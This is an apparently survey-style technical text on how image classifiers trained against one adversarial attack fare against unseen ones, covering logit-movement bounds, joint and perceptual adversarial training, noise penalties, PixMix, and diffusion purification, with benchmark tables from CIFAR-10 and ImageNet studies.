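To see whether expansion functions exist for neural networks, Dai and colleagues (2022) trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ or L2 attacks, some with a penalty on variation. Saving copies during training gave them 315 models for each source attack. They measured variation over the source and over a larger or combined Lp target, and in all four cases the points lay under a straight line with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging for Lp attacks, but the models were closely related, so the line may not bound other networks, and the experiment did not include warping, JPEG or glitch attacks. Dai and colleagues also note that their bounds can be quite loose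 and that it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks.

### A bound from how far each attack moves the logits

In 2025, Dai and colleagues removed the requirement that one attack contain the other. Their bound uses the logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before it picks the highest. Let h now be the whole network, and take two attacks C₁ and C₂, of which C₁ causes the higher average loss. For n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ (here a small chance of failure),

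L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × (average of D₁ + D₂ over the n images) + M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

D₁ is the farthest that attack C₁ can move an image's logits from their values on the untouched image, and D₂ is the corresponding distance for C₂. M₁ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss.

The proof has three steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, limits how far the average gap on n images can be from the true gap. This produces the last term.
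2. Because the loss can change only at the rate M₁, the gap on each image is at most M₁ times the distance between the logits under the two attacks.
3. The route from one attacked image to the other, by way of the untouched image, is at least as long as the direct one. So that distance is at most D₁ + D₂.

Containment is unnecessary because each attack is compared with the untouched picture.

As an invented example, take a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance between logits. On 10,000 images, a JPEG attack moves the logits by 1.5 on average and a glitch attack by 0.5. With ρ = 0.05, the sampling term is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.014, and the bound is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.014 = 0.214. The loss under JPEG is then at most 0.214 higher than under glitch. (A difference between two losses can range from −1 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality strictly gives a sampling term twice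 as large. That raises the bound to 0.227.)

If the attacks move the logits by 8 and 6, the bound is about 1.4. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. The network might still do well despite the large bound, because logits can move a long way without changing the predicted class. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged.

The bound can also be large when the gap is zero. If the two attacks are identical, their losses are equal, but the formula still adds the same distance twice. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound whenever the attacker may leave the picture unchanged. The loss under the milder attack is then at least the loss on unchanged pictures, so the gap can't exceed the harsher attack's term. In the first example, this lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.15, before the sampling term. The tighter bound doesn't involve the milder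 attack at all. It limits how far either attack can take a network from its normal behaviour, but doesn't measure how similar the two attacks are.

The theorem also does not apply directly to accuracy, because it needs a loss that is bounded and changes gradually. Counting errors gives a loss between 0 and 1, but that loss jumps when the predicted class changes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, changes gradually but has no upper limit in general. Its M₁ is √2, so even the modest movements in the first example allow a gap of 2.8, which is more than the loss of 2.3 for a ten-class network that guesses at random.

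Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a related bound, which limits the gap between the joint loss under both attacks and the loss on clean images. They fine-tuned L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks for 25 epochs to resist the StAdv warping attack, with and without a penalty on logit movement. The gap and the total logit movement rose together during fine-tuning. Both were lower with the penalty, which also improved union accuracy in many of their tests. This supports using logit movement as a training signal. But the data come from one pair of attacks and a few networks tracked during training, so they are weak evidence that logit movement would rank unrelated models correctly.

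The theory also applies only to a single fixed network, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. Training against JPEG changes the network, and therefore both D₁ and D₂. This training should reduce how far JPEG attacks move the logits, but the theorem doesn't determine whether glitch attacks then move them less, the same amount or more. The glitch-trained and JPEG-trained CIFAR-10 networks both satisfy the same inequality, even though one has almost no robustness to the attack used to train the other.

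## Training methods meant to cover unseen attacks

If two attacks exploit the same weakness in a network, training that repairs the weakness should raise accuracy under both. Evaluating defences built for unseen attacks therefore also tests how much the attacks have in common. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a large gain against one attack can raise the average as much as small gains against all of them. Where researchers have published accuracy under each attack, the gains are usually uneven.

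### Training against several attacks at once

In joint training, the developer runs two attacks on each training image and updates the weights using only the attacked version with the higher loss. Kang and colleagues tried this in 2019 with L∞ and L2 attacks on 100 ImageNet classes. The table compares their jointly trained networks with networks trained against L2 attacks alone at the same L2 size.

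| L2 size | L∞ size added | Mean UAR, L2 alone | Mean UAR, joint | L∞ UAR, L2 alone | L∞ UAR, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| 600 | 2 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| 1,200 | 4 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 2,400 | 8 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| 4,800 | 16 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 80.4 | 81.5 |

The best mean UAR hardly rose, and the score against L∞ barely changed even though the joint networks trained on L∞ attacks. The L2 attack is harder in every pair, since direct training reaches 59.1% against L2 at 2,400 but 66.9% against L∞ at 8. The higher-loss rule therefore probably picked the L2 image most of the time, which would make joint training nearly the same as L2 training.

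Adding L∞ attacks to L1 training at an L1 size of 306,000 lowered the L1 UAR from 87 to 62 and the L∞ UAR from 59 to 44. A conflict between the two attacks could explain the lower L1 UAR, but it is hard to see why training on L∞ attacks would make a network less robust to them. Joint training with elastic attacks was also erratic. The L∞ UAR collapsed at the middle sizes and recovered to 69 at the largest, where the elastic UAR dropped to 43. None of these jointly trained networks was as robust to elastic attacks as even the network with the lightest elastic-only training. These results look more like training runs that went wrong than proof that the attacks are incompatible. Tramèr and Boneh's joint training on CIFAR-10 kept most of the robustness to both L∞ and L1.

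Joint training is more useful when the developer knows which attacks to expect. In 2022, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor together and reached a union accuracy of 27.2% over those four attacks. A wider network trained the same way reached only 5.0%, perhaps because its training was too short. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested an earlier method that draws one attack at random for each batch of images. It matched the average accuracy of the higher-loss rule (54.3% against 54.2%) in 13 hours instead of 61, but its union accuracy was lower (30.8% against 37.4%).

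Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, argue that a single set of features has to compromise between different attack strengths. Their network takes the expected distortion size ε as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal signals:

output = (1 + Γ(ε)) × signal + B(ε)

A small added network computes Γ and B, and the developer trains on a mixture of attack sizes. On CIFAR-10, this ResNet-18 classified 93.9% of untouched images correctly when set to expect no attack, and 45.2% under attacks of 8/255 when set to expect those. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 gave 84.1% and 43.1%. The ResNet-18 also did better at sizes missing from its training, such as 6/255, where it scored 57.6% against 54.5% for ordinary adversarial training. But the setting has to be roughly right, because the ResNet-18 scored only 11.7% under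 attacks of 8/255 when set to expect no attack. These image experiments vary only the size of the pixel change, so they test unseen strengths, not unseen types of attack such as glitch.

### Learned noise, image mixing and more data

The Meta Noise Generator, which Divyam Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a classifier on learned noise instead of a fixed mixture of attacks. A second network produces the noise for each training picture, and it is trained so that learning from this noise lowers the classifier's error under several Lp attacks.

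PixMix repeatedly blends each training photograph with intricate pictures such as fractals, without using any attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's answers on the clean and attacked versions of an image. They tested both methods on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, mostly with a wide 28-layer network.

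| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on untouched images (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| PixMix alone (a different wide network) | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L2, labelled as size 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 |
| L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| Meta Noise Generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| L∞, 4/255, TRADES | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| The same with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞, 8/255, TRADES | 84.3 | 41.4 |
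| The same with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| L2, 0.5, with 50 million generated images | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| L∞, 4/255, with 50 million generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

In the main text, Kaufmann and colleagues compare the Meta Noise Generator's 51.1 with an Lp baseline of 21.4, a gain of nearly 30 points. That baseline is suspect because the network lost only 0.3 points on untouched images, while one trained against a weaker L2 attack lost 13.5. The training run may have failed, or its attack size may be mislabeled. The gain is 11.3 points over the L∞ network in the same comparison and 5.3 points over the L2 network trained at size 1.

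More data closes the remaining gap. Ordinary Lp training on images from a generative model, about a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10 contains, reaches the same UA2 and loses less accuracy on untouched images. (The Meta Noise Generator might also improve with more data, so this doesn't show that it is useless.)

PixMix raises UA2 by 7.8 points when added to L∞ training at 4/255 and by 6.0 at 8/255. Used alone, it raises UA2 by 7.6 points over an undefended network. The gains from PixMix and adversarial training are therefore roughly additive, as expected if the two methods repair different weaknesses. PixMix also raises accuracy on untouched images by two to three points. Doubling the perturbation size in L∞ training raises UA2 by 4.1 points but lowers accuracy on untouched images by 5.0.

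Kaufmann and colleagues report only averages for these methods, so it is unclear which attacks the gains came from. In the MultiRobustBench experiments, training on a million extra generated images improved robustness to Lp and JPEG attacks but reduced it for StAdv and ReColor. The 51.5 average could likewise combine gains on some attacks with losses on others.

### Penalising how far an attack moves the output

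The bounds on the gap between attacks suggest a more general approach, which is to keep any permitted change from moving the network's output very far. Dai and colleagues proposed variation regularisation for this in 2022. The developer minimises the average over training images of

L(f(x′), y) + λ × max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂

where x′ is the usual attacked image, h gives the logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find x₁ and x₂, the developer starts from two random versions of the picture and moves both at once, within the permitted limit, to push their logits apart. This second search can make training three times as expensive as ordinary adversarial training.

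Dai and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks of size 0.5. Every figure below counts an image only if the network also classified it correctly under the L2 training attack, so no figure can exceed the first row.

| Attack | No penalty (%) | With penalty, λ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 (used in training) | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| L2, 1 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| L∞, 12/255 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
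| JPEG, limit on each coefficient | 48.7 | 57.0 |
| JPEG, L1 limit | 6.4 | 21.8 |
| Elastic | 13.5 | 25.7 |
| StAdv | 0.8 | 34.4 |
| ReColor | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The developer computed the penalty on L2 noise alone, yet accuracy rose under both warping and JPEG, which is good evidence of a shared weakness. Accuracy on untouched images fell by 3.3 points. Accuracy under ReColor had almost no room to improve. The StAdv gain is well outside chance variation, since average accuracy over three training runs rose from 1.2% to 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

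The gains against pixel changes don't seem to come from weak attack searches. The penalised network's L2 score was 68.0% after AutoAttack's first search and 67.4% after the full collection. There was no equally strong check for warping.

The choice of training attack still matters. When Dai and colleagues used ReColor for both the attack and the penalty, accuracy under L2 rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, but accuracy under StAdv rose only from 0.0% to 0.2%. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy against ReColor was 86.6% with the ten search steps used in training and 39.1% with 100 steps. The penalty raised the 100-step accuracy to 72.9%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from preventing the network from learning defenses that work only against a short search.

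In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested four such penalties using the wide network and twelve attacks from the JPEG and glitch experiments. One is variation regularisation. Another measures how far the attack moves the logits from their values on the untouched picture. The other two measure how far random noise, either uniform or Gaussian, moves them, so they need no search for an attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained against L2 attacks.

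| Tested on | No penalty | Variation | Logit distance | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 91.1 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| L2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| L∞ | 29.4 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 27.4 | 32.0 |
| StAdv | 0.8 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| ReColor | 33.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 60.2 | 58.3 |
| JPEG | 64.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Glitch | 80.3 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
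| Elastic | 45.1 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Pixel | 15.0 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 21.3 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 29.1 | 28.7 | 26.7 | 25.7 |
| Gabor | 66.9 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Wood | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1 | 32.3 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 31.9 |
| Average of the twelve | 44.3 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Union of the twelve | 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

All four penalties raise the average by about five points, but most of the gain comes from a few attacks. With uniform noise, StAdv and ReColor account for 88% of the gain. ReColor scores vary a lot between similar networks, but its 26-point rise is probably more than chance. Accuracy under JPEG changes by −0.1 to +2.5 points, possibly because L2 training already gives most of the JPEG robustness that direct training would.

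Every penalty slightly lowers glitch accuracy, by up to 3.3 points, and lowers accuracy on untouched images in about the same proportion. Glitch accuracy is 88% of accuracy on untouched images without a penalty, and between 88% and 89% with one. So the penalties do not seem to make the network more sensitive to glitch in particular, but they don't repair whatever weakness glitch exploits either.

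The results for JPEG and glitch differ more clearly in networks trained against L∞. Uniform noise raised JPEG accuracy from 54.0% to 60.1% and StAdv accuracy from 6.3% to 42.3%, but lowered glitch accuracy from 75.9% to 67.1%. Here too, most of the drop in glitch accuracy matches a drop on untouched images, from 85.5% to 78.0%. The penalty also lowered accuracy against L∞ by ten points.

This last network has the highest union accuracy of the ten compared, at 8.4%. The L2-trained network with uniform noise has a union accuracy of 6.2%. If the twelve attacks succeeded on images independently of one another, its expected union accuracy would be about 0.006%, the product of its accuracies against each attack. If their successes overlapped as much as possible, it would be 22.6%, its lowest accuracy against any single attack. Evidently some images resist almost any attack, but many images that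 resist one attack are misclassified under another.

A stronger logit-distance penalty can improve robustness further. In a separate run with the penalty at twice the strength, StAdv accuracy reached 48.2%, and union accuracy over L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColor rose from 1.2% to 31.3%. Those four attacks exclude pixel, snow and kaleidoscope, which lower union accuracy over the full set of twelve.

### Perceptual adversarial training

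Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2020, which is to choose a training attack broad enough to include most of the others. In perceptual adversarial training, the attacker may change the picture in any way that keeps it looking similar, as measured by the LPIPS distance

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) is the list of rescaled internal signals that a trained network produces for the picture x. A faint pattern, a slight warp and a mild colour shift can all be small by this measure.

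Projecting an image back to the nearest permitted one is difficult for LPIPS. The training attack instead searches for the image that maximises

L(f(x′), y) − τ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

and raises τ tenfold over the course of the search. The attacker can overstep the limit early on, but doing so becomes increasingly costly.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50s with 100 ImageNet classes. The last column, calculated here, divides UA2 by accuracy on untouched images.

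| Training | Untouched images (%) | UA2 | UA2 as a share of untouched accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 | 22.0 |
| L2, 4,800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Perceptual | 75.0 | 26.2 | 34.9 |
| Perceptual with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 | 42.5 |

Perceptual training beats L2 training by 1.2 points, using the baseline of 25.0 in the paper's table. (The paper's text gives 22.6, which would make the gain 3.6.) Under attack, both networks keep the same share of their accuracy on untouched images, so the advantage seems to come from better general accuracy. The variation penalty adds 3.3 points, even though accuracy on untouched images falls by 5.6.

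The 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments by Dai and colleagues are more informative about the separate attacks. LPA is a strong attack with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and the union covers L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor. All figures are percentages.

| LPIPS limit in training | Variation penalty | Untouched | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | LPA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
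| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 |
| 1 | none | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 9.8 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 30.8 | 28.8 |

Doubling the LPIPS limit raised accuracy under StAdv by 59 points and lowered it under L∞ by 10. At the smaller limit, adding the variation penalty raised accuracy under StAdv by 39 points and lowered it under both L∞ and L2 by about 7. In both cases, robustness to warping rose while robustness to pixel noise fell, even though the training attack includes a good deal of both. Without the penalty, the network trained at a limit of 0.5 has almost no robustness to LPA, a stronger search within the same limit, so its training attack must have missed many harmful images.

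The LPIPS distance is computed with a network that can itself be attacked. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that CLIP encoders with L∞ adversarial training are better than ordinary CLIP encoders at judging which of two pictures is closer to a third, with or without an attack. Using the distance from such an encoder in place of LPIPS might produce a better training attack, but the result concerns similarity judgements, not robustness to unseen attacks.

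### Larger models and pretrained encoders

L∞ training also gives better results with newer architectures. In the 2023 benchmark, the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base had more than twice the UA2 of the L∞-trained ResNet-50, and both were more accurate under seven of the eight attacks. Under wood, for example, the ResNet-50 had 23.9% accuracy, the ConvNeXt 47.9% and the ViT 47.2%. Under Gabor, they had 1.2%, 12.8% and 19.5%. The ResNet-50 was slightly ahead under glitch. It was trained at 8/255 and the others at 4/255, so architecture isn't the only difference.

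The common way of choosing large robust models still favours L∞. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four strong ImageNet classifiers trained against L∞ attacks at 4/255, including the larger ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. It takes 17 more from a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under L∞ attacks of the same size. A high rank on such a leaderboard is weak evidence of robustness to glitch attacks, because glitch scores moved so little in 2023.

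Developers can also fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder on attacked images instead of training a classifier from scratch. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) compares three such methods, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, on 16 datasets under a ten-step L∞ attack of size 1/255. The attacker has the model's weights and gradients, which is enough for a fair test because a fine-tuned encoder has no filter or randomness to get around.

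The fine-tuning makes the encoder far less sensitive to small pixel changes, which is also the purpose of the penalties on logit movement. FARE keeps more of the sensitivity and is less robust. According to the paper, losing sensitivity also makes the encoder less expressive. If fine-tuning does act like the penalties, fine-tuned encoders should gain more robustness against JPEG than against glitch, but an attack of 1/255 can't test that.

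### Purification

Purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans the picture first, as the JPEG filter did. The usual version has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the incoming picture, enough to drown the attacker's changes.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noisy pictures into natural ones.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The developer uses no attack in training, so every attack is unseen. But the developer has to limit the noise, or it would erase the object itself. Large distortions such as polygons, snowflakes or shifted colour bars may survive the noise.

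As with the JPEG filter, a fair, or adaptive, test has to let the attacker optimise the attack through the defence, here the diffusion model. The model's randomness changes the gradient on each run, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. Another technique, BPDA, replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a similar one that does.

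*Divide and Conquer* (2025) tests its purifier with both techniques and with AutoAttack. Because these attacks take a lot of compute, it uses only 512 test images, so chance can shift an accuracy near 50% by about four points either way. The attacks search for bounded pixel changes, so a purifier that does well against them may still fail to remove glitch or warping.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one attack on a diffusion purifier, at a limit of 8/255, took about 2,000 GPU hours for just 100 images. Another started from 64 correctly classified images and used two high-end GPUs for two days. With more search steps, the measured accuracy fluctuated because the diffusion model sometimes spoiled an image that the classifier would otherwise have got right.

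*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that diffusion purifiers generalise well across attacks but are especially sensitive to colour variations, and that they lower accuracy on pictures slightly different from their training data. The glitch attack greys out the picture and shifts its colour channels, which gives reason to doubt that purification would handle it. The study deliberately used attackers who ignore the purifier, so the finding that purifiers generalise well may not hold under an adaptive attack.

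*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how attackers can also use diffusion models to make unrestricted adversarial examples, which have no limit on pixel change and beat current defences more often than bounded changes do. A purifier shifts an image towards the distribution of natural images its diffusion model has learned. An attacked image made by another diffusion model may already be close to that distribution, so the purifier would have little to remove.
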